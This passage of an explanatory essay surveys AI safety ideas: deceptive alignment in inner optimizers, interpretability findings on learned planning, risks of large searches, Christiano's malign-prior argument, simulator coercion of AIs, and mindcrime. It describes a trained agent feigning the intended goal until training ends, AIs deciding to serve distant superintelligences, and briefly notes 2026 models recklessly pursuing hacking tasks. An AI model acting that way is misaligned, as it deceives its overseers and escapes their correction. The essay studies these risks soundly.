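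Arbital lists conditions that would remove the danger at this stage, among them a search too weak to produce an optimizer and a space of candidates too restricted to contain one. Its example of a restricted space is three-layer networks with no feedback loops and fewer than a trillion neurons. A search for the best route through a fixed road map would also qualify, since its candidates are all routes, which cannot pursue goals.

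### Scoring well for another reason

An inner optimizer with the wrong objective should usually score badly, so the outer search will discard it. Hubinger and colleagues describe an exception. A robot on a three-by-three grid is supposed to go to corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. It will run five times, and if it goes to B on either of the first two runs, training will correct it so that it wants A from then on. Going to B straight away would therefore get it to B only once, while going to A twice first would let it reach B three times. A robot that understands this will go to A until training ends, which Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment.

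Hubinger and colleagues list three requirements for deceptive alignment. The system's objective must extend across training updates, the system must have some model of what training selects for, and it must expect the threat of modification to go away. Modern language models can easily describe how developers train them, so the second requirement no longer looks demanding. The first is harder to justify. Hubinger and colleagues say it is unclear when training would encourage such an objective, and suggest it is most likely when the task itself requires planning across episodes.

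*Open question* adds an argument that such a program is wasteful. If it has to reason its way to the conclusion "I should predict well", a smaller program could skip the reasoning and start from the conclusion, and the smaller program would never change its mind. The post conjectures that the smallest circuit that solves a problem can never be a daemon. It offers no proof, and explains why one would be hard to find: somebody may have scrambled the daemon's workings cryptographically, in which case no efficient procedure can take the circuit apart and extract the useful half. The conjecture would also leave practical training untouched, because gradient descent doesn't look for the smallest circuit. In the other direction, the post is "pretty convinced" that daemons are a real problem for Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that predicts by consulting every possible program, and traces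 the problem to "too much compute". (Agents inside such hypotheses are the subject of "Predicting with programs that contain agents".)

The easiest step to accept is that the outer search cannot detect the impostor, at least if it checks only behaviour on the test. Ofria's digital organisms stopped replicating whenever they received the test's inputs, and so got past a check without having any objective. Testing on a wider range of situations helps, but only up to a point. If the intended objective takes 20 bits to write down, there are about a million shorter ones, a number that doubles with each extra bit, and testers need a situation that exposes each of those that would otherwise pass.

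An outer search could also examine how its candidates work inside. Hubinger and colleagues considered this out of reach in 2019, and worried that it would require the examiner to be better at finding problems than the candidate is at hiding them. Researchers have since read plans out of some networks.

### What researchers have found inside trained networks

Most of the detailed evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push may make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game over 250 million moves without a built-in simulator. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read from the network's internal activity which way the player would next push a box off each square. Together,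 these readings formed routes from boxes to targets. The network extended the routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time, and seemed to replace a route when it proved blocked.

To check that the network used these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels where it normally takes a short route instead of a long one, then edited its activity so that it represented the short route as unused. When the route was the player's own, the network solved the level by the long route in 90% to 99% of trials, depending on which layer they edited. When the route was for a box, it did so in 56% to 81%. Random edits of the same size worked in at most about a third of trials. The plans also improved when the experimenters made the network wait five moves before acting.

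Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced part of the algorithm in the weights of a similar network. They identified 59 channels of its memory that store planned moves and 37 that do not. Erasing what the planning channels carried over from the previous step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, against 10.5% for the others. Erasing a random 37 of the planning channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the larger number of planning channels does not fully explain the difference. When a planned route runs into an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and deletes the last few steps, which lets another route emerge. The researchers found the same structures in four more networks trained separately.

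This is good evidence that ordinary training can produce something very like a search, which in 2019 was mostly conjecture. It doesn't refute the claim that gradient descent rarely favours search, because Sokoban gives the player a new maze every time, which falls under the exception. Bush and colleagues say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. Neither study found an objective other than solving the level. The plans concern boxes and end when the level does, so nothing in them could give the network an incentive to influence its training.

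Finding a search inside a network doesn't establish that the search determines what the network does. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined the network behind Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine, in which earlier researchers had found learned look-ahead. They worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped at each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer had the winning move but the final output was a different one. The look-ahead had worked normally, but later layers overrode it in favour of safer-looking play. When Sandmann and colleagues shifted the network's activity away from that preference, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. The danger from an inner optimizer is therefore limited by how much it controls the output. The result also shows that scores can understate what a network is able to do.

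The direct evidence of planning is thinner for language models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an analysis by Lindsey and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Haiku planned a single line of verse, activating features for candidate rhyme words at the end of one line of a couplet before writing the next. The Claude models in the hacking-test incidents of 2026 showed far more capable planning, but they were recklessly pursuing the task their testers had set. None of these cases includes a program that earned a high score to serve some other objective, which is the step that turns an inner optimizer into a hostile one.

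### How large should the search be?

Suppose, even so, that hostile candidates exist but are very rare. Let the best of N honest candidates be worth log₁₀ N, so that the winner out of ten is worth 1, the winner out of a hundred is worth 2, and so on. One candidate in a million is hostile. If a hostile candidate is present it always wins, and acting on it costs 100. The chance that at least one of the N candidates is hostile is

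h = 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ᴺ,

and the expected value of running the search and using the winner is

(1 − h) · log₁₀ N − 100h.

| Candidates examined | Chance that one is hostile | Expected value of using the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 2.9 |
| 4,200 | 0.4% | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 3.0 |
| 45,500 | 4.4% | 0 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | −5.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | −61 |

Making the search ten times as large adds 1 to the value of an honest winner but multiplies the risk by nearly ten. At about 4,200 candidates, one more candidate raises the honest winner's value by roughly 0.0001 and raises the expected loss by about the same amount. Beyond that point, each added candidate does more harm than good, even though the search costs nothing to run.

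Halving every estimate would not help here, although it corrected for the optimizer's curse. The errors are rare and enormous, and they always reach the top of the list, so beyond a certain size a high score is no longer a reason to use the winner.

But the losses in the table assume that the agent always uses the winner. An agent that knows the odds can run the search of 100,000 and discard the winner, since using it is worth −5. The search is then worth 0, which is less than the 3.2 the agent could have had from a search of 4,200. This is consistent with the rule that finer-grained evidence is never worth less, because knowing the winner out of 100,000 is not enough to identify the winner out of the first 4,200. If the agent keeps the whole list in the order it was generated, it can ignore everything after the first 4,200 candidates and still get the 3.2.

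The larger search can therefore do worse than nothing only if the agent follows a fixed rule of acting on the top score, is wrong about the odds, or suffers harm by some route other than the answer, such as a candidate that does damage while it runs. An agent that believes only one candidate in a billion is hostile will choose to examine about four million candidates and expect a value of about 6. If the real rate is one in a million, its true expected value is about −98. Good's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns only what the agent expects given its own beliefs. Some doubt about the rate can prevent such a loss. An agent that thinks the two rates equally likely will stop at about 8,400 candidates, where its expected value is still about 3.1 even if the higher rate is correct.

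Nobody has measured a rate like one in a million, and it may not be a meaningful quantity for real training, because gradient descent moves in small steps from one network to a similar one rather than drawing candidates at random. Hubinger and colleagues point out that it can only reach an optimizer if the partly formed versions along the way also score reasonably well.

### Reading a hostile answer

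An agent can ignore an adviser's message, just as it can throw away the winner of a search. Good's argument therefore applies to any message from an adviser that may be hostile, as long as the agent knows how honest and hostile advisers really write. A clever adviser may foresee the agent's response and write something different, but an agent that has foreseen this too can still do as well as it would have done without advice. So an agent with accurate expectations cannot expect to lose by reading the message, whatever the adviser wants, provided that the message is the adviser's only influence on the outcome.

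A search can leave an agent no worse off and still get it less than it could have had. Jessica Taylor's *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?* describes this in a formal model. An agent wants to send a rocket to Neptune and simulates an alien civilisation to ask for a design. A design works only if a hash function, which scrambles any text into a string of bits, turns it into a string beginning with 100 zeros. The agent can check any design it is given but has no hope of finding a working one by trial and error, since a random design has about one chance in 10³⁰ of working. The aliens know two working designs, one of which is treacherous, meaning it partly serves the aliens' ends. They offer the treacherous one and the agent uses it. The agent cares more about getting a working rocket than about avoiding treachery, so it is still better off than if it had never asked.

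The aliens' power depends entirely on knowing a fact that the agent doesn't. If the agent knew both designs, it would pick the honest one and ignore the aliens. Taylor finds this gap in knowledge odd because the agent runs the simulation, so everything the aliens work out is computed on the agent's own hardware. An idealised agent should be able to learn all of it directly. A commenter on the post agreed that this is probably possible in principle, but suspected that extracting the facts would conflict with running efficiently.

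Taylor's follow-up, *Maximally efficient agents will probably have an anti-daemon immune system*, partly concedes the point. Taylor expects the most efficient agents to contain daemons and to use some of their resources to suppress them, much as a whale's body uses some of its resources to suppress cancer. A commenter asks how this overhead compounds if every level of an organisation has to guard against the level below. If security adds 10% at each of ten levels, the total resources needed grow by a factor of about 2.6. A careful reader still does not expect to lose by reading a search's results under these conditions, but the precautions now use resources, and the results may not be worth them.

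An answer can also damage the reader's judgement, and correct expectations about advisers won't prevent that. In one of Turner's thought experiments, human graders spend 5,000 years studying a plan, and some plans contain sequences of actions that impair the graders and make them return an absurdly high mark. A reader who might be affected in that way is in Ulysses' position, because they can choose to ignore the message before reading it but may not be able to afterwards.

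### Choosing a way to search

Alex Turner's essay, *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (2022), applies the intuition behind Good's theorem to an offer to check one more plan for free. Turner would accept the offer for everyday plans. But an agent that searches every possible sequence of actions over a long period will find plans that exploit flaws in its evaluation method, and it will rank those highest. The hostile candidate here is just a list of actions and needs no objective of its own, because the search selects it for exploiting those flaws.

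The essay illustrates this with two children. A mother makes one care about working hard and the other care about what she would judge to be hard work. They behave alike when young. As the second child gets cleverer, he notices flaws in her judgement, such as that she gives slightly better marks to plans that involve the gym teacher, because she has a crush on the gym teacher. Much later he discovers that scribbling certain runes on a blackboard and tilting his head at 63 degrees gets a mark of ten million instead of the usual 8 or 9. The first child has no reason to look for such plans, having been made to care about working hard and not about her marks.

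Turner concludes that a sensible agent would not search this way. It can reason about its own reasoning, and it will predict that generating every plan and taking the top score leads to a plan it was tricked into rating highly. One commenter on the essay described the flawed agent as a program that evaluates what would happen if it carried out plan X, but never what would happen if it generated plans by method Y. If it evaluated method Y, it would discard it. The well-informed agent in the model of search size did evaluate its method, and working out one curve was enough to show that it should stop at 4,200.

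The reasoning only protects an agent with the right goal. If an agent aims only for a high mark, a plan that fools the marker succeeds, and reflection will make the agent better at finding such plans. In *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans* (2022), Turner therefore advises against building any system in which one part tries to get high marks from another. He is about 95% confident that nobody will train a marker that can withstand an opponent of similar ability, and about 90% confident even if the marker is somewhat cleverer. He also appeals to the non-adversarial principle: "We should not be constructing a computation that is trying to ..." Even if the defences hold, the two parts waste effort working against each other.

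Wei Dai objected in the comments that an agent barred from part of the space of plans still searches the rest, which may also contain bad plans. People consider few plans and still fall for cults and crazy ideologies, some of which came from sincere attempts to answer hard questions. An AI as capable as a whole society would presumably have to search as much as a society does, and would run into dangerous ideas at least as often. He added that an agent that gives up maximising may lose out to one that doesn't. Turner replied that most of the work in real planning goes into deciding what to consider, that he rarely compares more than three plans, and that the right question is how large the remaining risk is.

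Choosing a search method is also a search, as Dai's objection implies, but it can be a very small one. If an agent compares ten methods that it understands, and one candidate in a million is hostile, the comparison adds almost no risk. This no longer holds if the methods are programs produced by a large search, because a hostile program could win the comparison as any other candidate could. Turner's answer also requires the agent to predict how often a method will go wrong, and an agent that misjudges the odds will approve a dangerous method even after careful thought. How far limits on search can make up for such misjudgments depends on how the hazards combine, which "When the expected value of more computation is negative" discusses.

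## Predicting with programs that contain agents

Prediction can also be a search over programs. Given a record of past observations, such as the bits from a camera, a predictor can look for programs that print the same record and see what they print next. Some of these programs may simulate a universe, and agents in that universe may be able to affect what the program prints. In 2016 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that this would let hostile agents control the most important forecasts of an otherwise ideal predictor.

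### The universal prior

The ideal in question is Solomonoff induction. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* describes it as weighting hypotheses by their simplicity and then updating the weights by Bayesian reasoning. The hypotheses are all the programs that run on some chosen universal computer, meaning one that can imitate any other. Each program is a string of bits, and a program of ℓ bits has weight 2^−ℓ, the chance of producing it by tossing a fair coin for every bit. The universal prior gives a sequence x the weight

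M(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p), summed over every program p whose output begins with x.

To predict the next bit, the predictor discards every program whose output disagrees with the data and compares the weights of those that remain. The probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1) / (M(x0) + M(x1)), where x1 means the data so far followed by a 1.

Suppose the data are 010101 and only two programs fit them. An 8-bit program alternates forever, and a 12-bit program prints 010101 and then only 1s. Their weights are 2⁻⁸ and 2⁻¹², so the odds are 16 to 1 and the next bit is 0 with probability 94%. If the next bit is 1 instead, the shorter program no longer fits the data and the longer one gets all the weight.

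If a 500-bit program generates the true data, this method makes at most 500 mistakes, however long the data go on. A mistake here means giving the true bit a probability of one half or less. Each mistake at least halves M(x), and M(x) can never fall below 2⁻⁵⁰⁰ because the 500-bit program always matches the data.

Nobody can carry out the method exactly, because some programs run forever without printing another bit and no general procedure can identify them all. The weights also depend on the choice of universal computer. The usual answers are that computable approximations exist and that different choices of computer eventually lead to the same predictions. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that these answers are in tension, because the approximations do not always converge.

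### How agents could take over a forecast

Christiano's argument, which Mark Xu expanded in 2020, goes roughly as follows.

1. Some short programs generate whole universes. Simple laws can produce complicated worlds, and the universal prior penalises a program's length but not its running time.
2. Life evolves in some of these universes and spreads. The program needs no extra bits to describe the agents, since the laws of physics produce them.
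3. Some of the agents discover that a short program could generate their universe. They infer that anyone who uses the universal prior gives weight to programs that simulate it.
4. Some of them care about other universes. They work out where people are using the universal prior to make important decisions, and what data those people have fed into it.
5. They write a copy of the data in some part of their universe that is easy to describe. A short program can then simulate the universe and print what is written there, and it survives because it matches the data.
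6. When the predictor reaches a decision they care about, they write whatever continuation will bring about the result they want.

If programs containing manipulative agents outweigh the others, the agents decide what the predictor forecasts at that moment. The prior is then malign. The harm is an output hazard because it happens only if somebody relies on the forecast. The influence is acausal, meaning that no signal passes between the universes and each side acts on its reasoning about the other.

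*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* gives an example of a decision worth influencing. People want the conclusions that someone will reach after a year of thinking in a sealed room, but they don't want to wait. They ask a predictor what that person will eventually write, and act on its answer. A program that had matched all the earlier data could then supply its own report instead.

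Step 5 may hold even though a program that simulates the real universe should be simpler than one that simulates another universe whose inhabitants are copying it. The honest program also has to find the camera, a single device on one planet among an enormous number, and describing its position may take far more bits than describing the laws of physics. The agents can choose whichever place in their universe is easiest to describe. A commenter on a later post imagines sending a rocket to the exact centre of a universe to leave a plaque for anyone outside who simulates that universe and looks at the middle.

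The agents can also choose which predictors to target. Xu suggests that they look for predictors whose choice of computer makes the agents' own universe short to describe. One possible defence is to choose the computer using details of a historical record, so that agents elsewhere would have to simulate that history to know which universes that computer makes short to describe.

### Counting the bits

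Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) quotes a comparison by Wei Dai that clarifies the competition. Predictoria is the real universe, which contains the predictor. Adversaria is another universe with the same laws of physics but different starting conditions, and its inhabitants run simulations of Predictoria that they can interfere with. To print the predictor's data by simulating either universe, a program needs the laws, the starting conditions, and a pointer (a description of where to read the data). The figures below are invented.

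| Part of the program | Real Predictoria | Simulation in Adversaria |
|---|---|---|
| Laws of physics | 300 bits | 300 bits |
| Starting conditions | 50 bits | 60 bits |
| Pointer | 150 bits | 110 bits |
| Total | 500 bits | 470 bits |

The laws cancel out, so the result depends on the other two rows. Each bit doubles the odds, so a 30-bit difference makes the simulation 2³⁰ (about a billion) times as likely. If the simulation's pointer took 170 bits instead of 110, its total would be 530 and the odds would be a billion to one against it. Small errors in counting bits can therefore change the conclusion enormously.

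Dai supposes that Adversaria runs a trillion simulations at once. A program must then specify which simulation to read. If the simulations are in a numbered list, this takes about 40 bits, since 2⁴⁰ is about a trillion. Each simulation therefore has about a trillionth of the weight that a single one would have had, so all of them together have no more weight than one.

Extra simulations do help if they don't make the pointers longer. Suppose both universes contain 2⁷⁰ planets, and a program picks one by its number, using 70 bits. The real planet has weight 2⁻⁷⁰. If the inhabitants of Adversaria turn 2⁴⁰ of their planets into replicas of it, the replicas have a combined weight of 2⁻³⁰, which puts them 40 bits ahead. Dai seems to have this kind of case in mind, because he describes the simulations as full-scale physical reconstructions. The simulators gain by occupying a larger share of the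 possible pointers, with short pointers weighted more heavily, so one copy in a very conspicuous place can outweigh a trillion in obscure ones. Since their share can't exceed 1, they can't gain more than the 150 bits that the honest program in the table uses for its own pointer.

A program that predicts interference must also specify when it will happen. Wyeth points out that few moments are easy to specify, since fewer than about a million can have descriptions shorter than 20 bits. As history goes on without interference, the predictor should learn that it is not in a simulation of this kind. But Wyeth expects it to learn this slowly, and thinks fear of Adversaria could affect Predictoria for many years, especially around important moments. Dai suggests that the simulators could end each simulation soon after interfering and start another from an untouched copy, so that their weight never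 declines. But each restart comes later in Adversaria's history, and later times generally take more bits to specify.

### Whether the agents could do it

Michael Cohen, replying to Christiano, doubted that the agents could control what a program prints. Nothing inside the simulated universe depends on the output, so the agents can't observe which part of their universe the program is printing. They also can't tell whether it prints a particular mark as a 0 or a 1, and for every program that uses one encoding there is another of the same length that uses the opposite one.

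Christiano answered that programs that read the marks the wrong way would already have failed to match the data. The agents also don't need to know the right place, because they can write in many conspicuous places at once. Only a tiny share of the possible ways of reading a universe read one particular camera on Earth, and the agents only need to reach a larger share than that. Cohen's objection here seems to me the weaker point in his case, but Christiano's reply doesn't establish how large the two shares are.

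Cohen later put rough numbers on the steps. He guessed 18 bits for agents to emerge, 18 for them to act before the output starts, 40 for them to guess correctly how the program reads their universe, 15 for them to decide to copy important data, and 5 for them to decide on a later betrayal, for a total of 96 bits. He guessed that a program could pick out important data directly, with no agents involved, for 30 bits. On these figures the direct program is favored by 66 bits, or about 70 billion billion to one. After further discussion he cut the 40, for which his original range was 18 to 150, to 25. Christiano thought that agents could always create some pattern that was easier to describe than "important data". Neither of them had a way to measure these quantities, and their guesses range from the agents having complete control to having none.

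In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, the blogger nostalgebraist objects to step 4. Agents in a computable universe can't compute the universal prior, so they can't simulate anyone who uses it. They could simulate someone who uses an approximation, but if the approximation runs their own universe as one of its programs, they are simulating themselves. Such a simulation always runs slower than the original, since it also has to reproduce irrelevant galaxies. By the time it reaches the moment when somebody reads their message, that moment has already passed. People who build practical predictors will also prefer fast programs, which excludes programs that simulate universes. The agents could therefore influence only predictors they can't understand.

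A commenter replied that agents rarely need an exact simulation. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess how officials decide whom to trust without an exact copy of the government. This is a reasonable account of how agents could find a predictor, but they must also match the predictor's data. Camera data include noise as well as people and weather, and a single wrong bit rules out a deterministic program. Christiano himself acknowledged that exact historical simulation might require enough computation to make the universal prior harmless once it has been updated on real data.

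Wyeth adds further conditions. Adversaria must be simple, and intelligent life must evolve there fairly early, because a pointer to a very late time may be long enough to cancel the simulators' advantage. Its inhabitants must have a great deal of computing power and care strongly about influencing other universes. Wyeth suspects that caring about this is a philosophical mistake. They may also have to coordinate with rival simulators. Predictoria must be computable and preferably simple, yet somebody in it must be able to reason about Adversaria. Any of these conditions might be met, but each one that only some universes meet reduces the simulators' weight.

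### When being simulated is the likeliest explanation

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described a related danger that doesn't require anyone to use the universal prior. In the Arbital article *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*, a distant superintelligence runs many copies of an AI, so similar that the original can't tell whether it is one of them. The original AI concludes that it is probably a copy and that the superintelligence is the most likely cause of everything it observes. If its designers told it to serve its programmers, and it identifies them as whoever causes the keystrokes it receives, it may start to serve the superintelligence.

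Arbital expects this to work by default under three conditions. The AI must reason about what causes its observations, treating itself as part of the world. It must believe that distant superintelligences probably care about what happens in our part of the universe and use logical decision theories, under which an agent chooses as if its choice also determined what accurate models of it will do. Finally, its goals must depend on its beliefs about its surroundings in an exploitable way. The immediate harm comes from the AI's own model of the superintelligence, so Arbital advises designers to keep most AIs from thinking about distant superintelligences at all.

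Christiano commented on the article that this is probably futile, since humans can already imagine such scenarios. He was more hopeful about correcting the errors. If the AI makes only a few mistakes because of its beliefs about simulations, and people correct them, the total damage is limited. But the mistakes could affect every prediction system at once and last until a human steps in. An AI that was 99.999% sure it was in a simulation might make tens of thousands of mistakes, but Christiano would call that a failure to learn, because the AI should have noticed the pattern after being wrong a hundred times.

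The guarantee for the universal prior supports him on the number of mistakes. Giving the truth a probability of 0.001% loses about 17 bits, so a predictor whose data come from a 500-bit program can make this mistake at most 30 times. But the guarantee doesn't limit when the mistakes happen. In the table, the simulators could predict perfectly for a century, use their 30-bit lead to give one false forecast, and then drop out. If that forecast concerns something irreversible, it doesn't matter that the predictor is reliable afterwards. The guarantee also assumes that the program generating the data doesn't contain the predictor. This assumption fails if people act on the forecasts and so change what happens. And a false forecast about an option that nobody takes may never be discovered.

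The reply to Christiano on Arbital was that the AI might be right to think it is probably in a simulation. Simulating an early AI would take a superintelligence little computing power. If the AI can be influenced only when it correctly expects millions of simulations, the superintelligence has a reason to run them, and removing false beliefs will not help. Wyeth once concluded from the same idea, more reassuringly, that if being in a simulation really is likely, people should take it seriously too, and a predictor that does so isn't under attack.

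Wyeth partly changed his mind after a conference on agent foundations. Solomonoff induction allows observations to come from anywhere, including the inside of a star or a cloud of dust, and doesn't assume that the predictor is a physical thing that can reason. It is therefore surprising, under Solomonoff induction, that the data come from a decision-maker's sensors. Adversaria explains this, because simulators would only be interested in decision-makers. Wyeth compares this to someone who reasons that it is remarkable to be a thinking being and not a rock, so a thinking creator with a personal interest in them must exist. People can reject that reasoning because they already know that only thinking beings ask the question. By this argument, the predictor's extra confidence in a simulation is an error that somebody might exploit. Wyeth still guesses that the universal prior is probably not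 malign in practice.

Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, agrees that the universal prior isn't essential. In Matolcsi's story, humanity asks an honest oracle whether fighting some neighbouring aliens or giving in to their demands will make the President happier in ten years. By ordinary reasoning, fighting is the better choice. But the oracle reasons that it is probably in a simulation that takes little compute, run by somebody who wants to influence real oracles, and that most such simulators have values closer to the aliens'. These simulators would show the oracle a happy President only if it recommended giving in. It therefore predicts that giving in will turn out better, and the humans hand over their planets.

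Matolcsi finds two faults in this arrangement. The oracle and the humans have different evidence about being simulated, since a farmer on the border can reason that nobody interested only in the oracle would simulate a farmer. More importantly, the humans asked for a probability when they needed an expected value. If there are a million simulated oracles for every real one, but the real decision affects a trillion lives and each simulated decision affects one, then the real decision matters a million times as much as all the simulated ones combined. The right policy is therefore to treat the decision at hand as real, even though it is almost certainly simulated.

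This is a good remedy for an agent that knows what it values and can weigh the stakes. It doesn't help an AI that is still working out whom to serve, because false beliefs about its surroundings could change its goals as well as its forecasts. The simulators might also threaten to punish disobedience, a case covered in "Threats that work only on an agent that thinks about them".

### Whether more computing power makes it worse

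A predictor can't fall under the influence of a simulated civilisation if it never runs the simulation. In the comments on Wyeth's post, one reader proposed limiting both the length of the programs considered and the number of steps they can run. The predictor's total error is then limited by the length of the best program that satisfies both conditions. Another reader pointed out that any realistic time limit would also exclude programs that simulate the real universe, which is extremely slow to compute. The predictor would have to use some efficient forecasting method instead, which might be an inner optimizer with aims of its own. The same reader offered about $400 for an explanation of why the limit on errors would rule this out.

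Relaxing the time limit lets in more programs, but the true one is not necessarily let in first. Suppose three programs have matched all the data so far. The figures are again invented. The simulation is the 530-bit one, which ranks below the true program when time is unlimited.

| Program | Length | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast approximation | 900 bits | 10¹² |
| Simulation in Adversaria | 530 bits | 10⁵⁰ |
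| Real Predictoria | 500 bits | 10⁶⁰ |

With a limit of 10¹² steps, the predictor can run only the approximation. At 10⁵⁰ steps it can also run Adversaria, which is 370 bits shorter and so gets almost all the weight. At 10⁶⁰ steps it can also run the program for the real universe, and the simulators' share of the weight falls to about a billionth. More computing power therefore first corrupts the predictions and then corrects them. If the simulation took 470 bits, no amount of computing power would correct them.

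Adversaria could be faster to run than the real universe if it were just large enough for one civilisation, and that civilisation had found shortcuts for forecasting the camera. But shortcuts tend to be inexact, so a program that uses them will probably make errors that the program for the real universe doesn't. Nobody knows whether the simulators would lead at any level of computing power.

A softer limit may not help. The speed prior, a variant of the universal prior, penalises slow programs by adding roughly the logarithm of their running time to their length. In the example, this raises the approximation's total to 940 bits, the simulation's to 696 and the real universe's to 699. The simulation was 30 bits behind the real universe without the penalty but is now about 3 bits ahead, because the real universe takes even longer to run.

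Running a whole universe is far beyond any existing computer, and one commenter on nostalgebraist's post concludes that programs of this kind contribute exactly nothing to any approximation we could run. But Matolcsi's oracle can be influenced without simulating its simulators, because it reasons in general terms about what they would probably want. An AI might be able to do that with a tiny fraction of the computing power, so a limit on running time offers much less protection against this kind of influence. An AI that can reason this well may also understand why it should weigh the stakes, but only if its designers have asked it for good decisions and not just for the most probable observation.

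## Modelling a mind in enough detail to create it

A program that simulates a universe may contain people, and so may a program that tries to predict one person very accurately. If a simulated person can suffer, running the program can wrong them, whatever its output. Nick Bostrom called this "mind crime" in *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagines an AI that creates trillions of conscious simulations to study human psychology, then destroys them once they stop being informative. Two years earlier, *Computation Hazards* had used suffering simulated people as its first example of the harm that vast amounts of computation might do. Nathan Rourke's book *Mind Crime* (2025), discussed in Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics*, extends the term to any abuse of digital minds, but the original worry was about beings nobody had set out to create.

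A simulated mind might also harm the system that runs it, if the mind is hostile and the system is careless.

### From an accurate model to a person

The argument for mindcrime has four premises.

1. Running the right computation is enough to produce sentience, whatever the hardware.
2. Predicting a person accurately sometimes requires a computation of that kind.
3. Sentient beings inside a computation matter morally.
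4. A search may create and delete very many of them.

Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, tentatively accept the first premise, and think that a sufficiently faithful emulation of a human brain would be conscious. Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Nonperson Predicates* gives a reason to take the idea seriously. Suppose a model predicts what Yudkowsky would say if asked whether he is conscious. He writes that the model will say, "for much the same reason I do", that it is Eliezer Yudkowsky and seems to have subjective experiences. Anyone who thinks that he has experiences and the model doesn't needs to point to a difference between them.

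*Only what is alive can be conscious* quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth's view that feelings are bound up with how a living body regulates itself, and that the processes behind them are not computational. If so, a simulated brain feels nothing, just as a simulated storm gets nobody wet. But Seth qualifies his view with "perhaps" and "likely". Someone who is 90% sure that he is right should cut their estimate of the expected harm by a factor of ten, and a search could easily cancel that reduction by running ten times as many models.

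For the second premise, Yudkowsky compares predicting people to predicting planets. Early astronomers predicted the planets' movements with cycles and epicycles. Their successors did much better by calculating where each planet would be from moment to moment, and could deduce that Neptune existed from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. An AI looking for the best way to predict human behaviour might likewise end up simulating people in detail. In an example from Arbital's *Mindcrime*, a model of Fred could be a person without being Fred.

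The comparison also counts against the premise. The calculations that led to Neptune's discovery treated Uranus as little more than a moving mass, leaving out its weather and chemistry because those don't affect its orbit. An accurate prediction needs detail only about what affects the answer. Arbital concedes that an efficient AI might work with probabilities over many possible states of mind and never compute one exact person, but replies that the parts it does compute might still be enough for consciousness. Yudkowsky reasonably asks how anybody could know that they aren't, but nobody knows that they are, either, and this premise seems the least secure of the four.

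The third premise depends on what gives a being moral standing. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) suggests that sentience may be enough to make an entity a "moral patient", meaning one that matters for its own sake. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) assumes that sentience, which it defines as having experiences that feel good or bad, is also necessary. *Artificial Persons* (2026) disagrees that it is necessary. A system that felt nothing could in principle count as a person if it had a sense of justice and a conception of the good, the two capacities by which the philosopher John Rawls defined persons. On that view, deleting a model could wrong it even if it could not suffer.

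Phil Goetz complained in a comment that the Arbital article switches between "sentient" and "sapient". At least all mammals are sentient, whereas "sapient" really means "intelligent". If intelligence is the relevant property, building any advanced AI is already mindcrime. The choice matters because nobody can check a program for the relevant property before deciding which property it is.

The fourth premise concerns how many minds an AI might create. Human scientists discard many hypotheses, and Yudkowsky suggests that an AI might discard trillions, some of them people "who die when they are disproven". Nothing limits the AI to one model per human. Bostrom and Shulman add that running the same program twice produces twice as much experience as running it once. An AI could also create minds by modelling alien civilisations or possible new versions of itself. It could even create one if the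 most efficient program for an internal task, such as allocating memory, happens to be conscious.

Bostrom thinks that whether it is wrong to create a sentient simulation depends largely on the conditions in which the simulated beings live, and especially on how their lives feel to them.

### Weather, voters, characters and emulations

A weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and calculates the temperature, pressure and wind in each. It can be huge and very accurate without representing any beliefs or feelings, so neither size nor accuracy is enough to make a mind. Alexei Andreev, however, guessed in a comment on Arbital that any sufficiently large computation, even a multiplication, would probably create sentient life by accident. He gave no argument. Bostrom and Shulman note that many theories of consciousness, read literally, imply that extremely simple systems are slightly conscious.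 They take this as a reason to doubt the theories or the literal reading.

A coarse model of a voter might be a formula that calculates the probability of their next vote from their age, income and past votes. It may predict that vote better than the voter's friends can, using only a few multiplications. But it is useless for predicting what the voter would say in an hour's argument about politics. The second premise is therefore much more plausible for an AI that has to predict everything a person might do than for one that has to answer a narrow question.

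A novelist's character is harder to judge. *Mental Models Of People Can Be People* defines a mental model of a person as the processes and information in a brain that generate a character's behaviour, and argues that some of these models are detailed enough to be conscious and to matter morally. But a writer who works out how a grieving character would behave is probably using the same faculties that produce the writer's own grief, so any grief felt may be the writer's alone. Bostrom and Shulman make a similar distinction between two performances by digital actors that would look the same to an audience. They would let a contented digital mind play a character in pain, as human actors do, but not if its "method acting" created an inner character who suffered while the actor was comfortable.

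A neuron-level emulation of a human brain is the clearest case of a model that would be a person. It reproduces the computation that the neurons carry out, so someone who accepts the first premise can deny that it is conscious only by claiming that finer details of the brain matter. Nobody has yet emulated a whole human brain.

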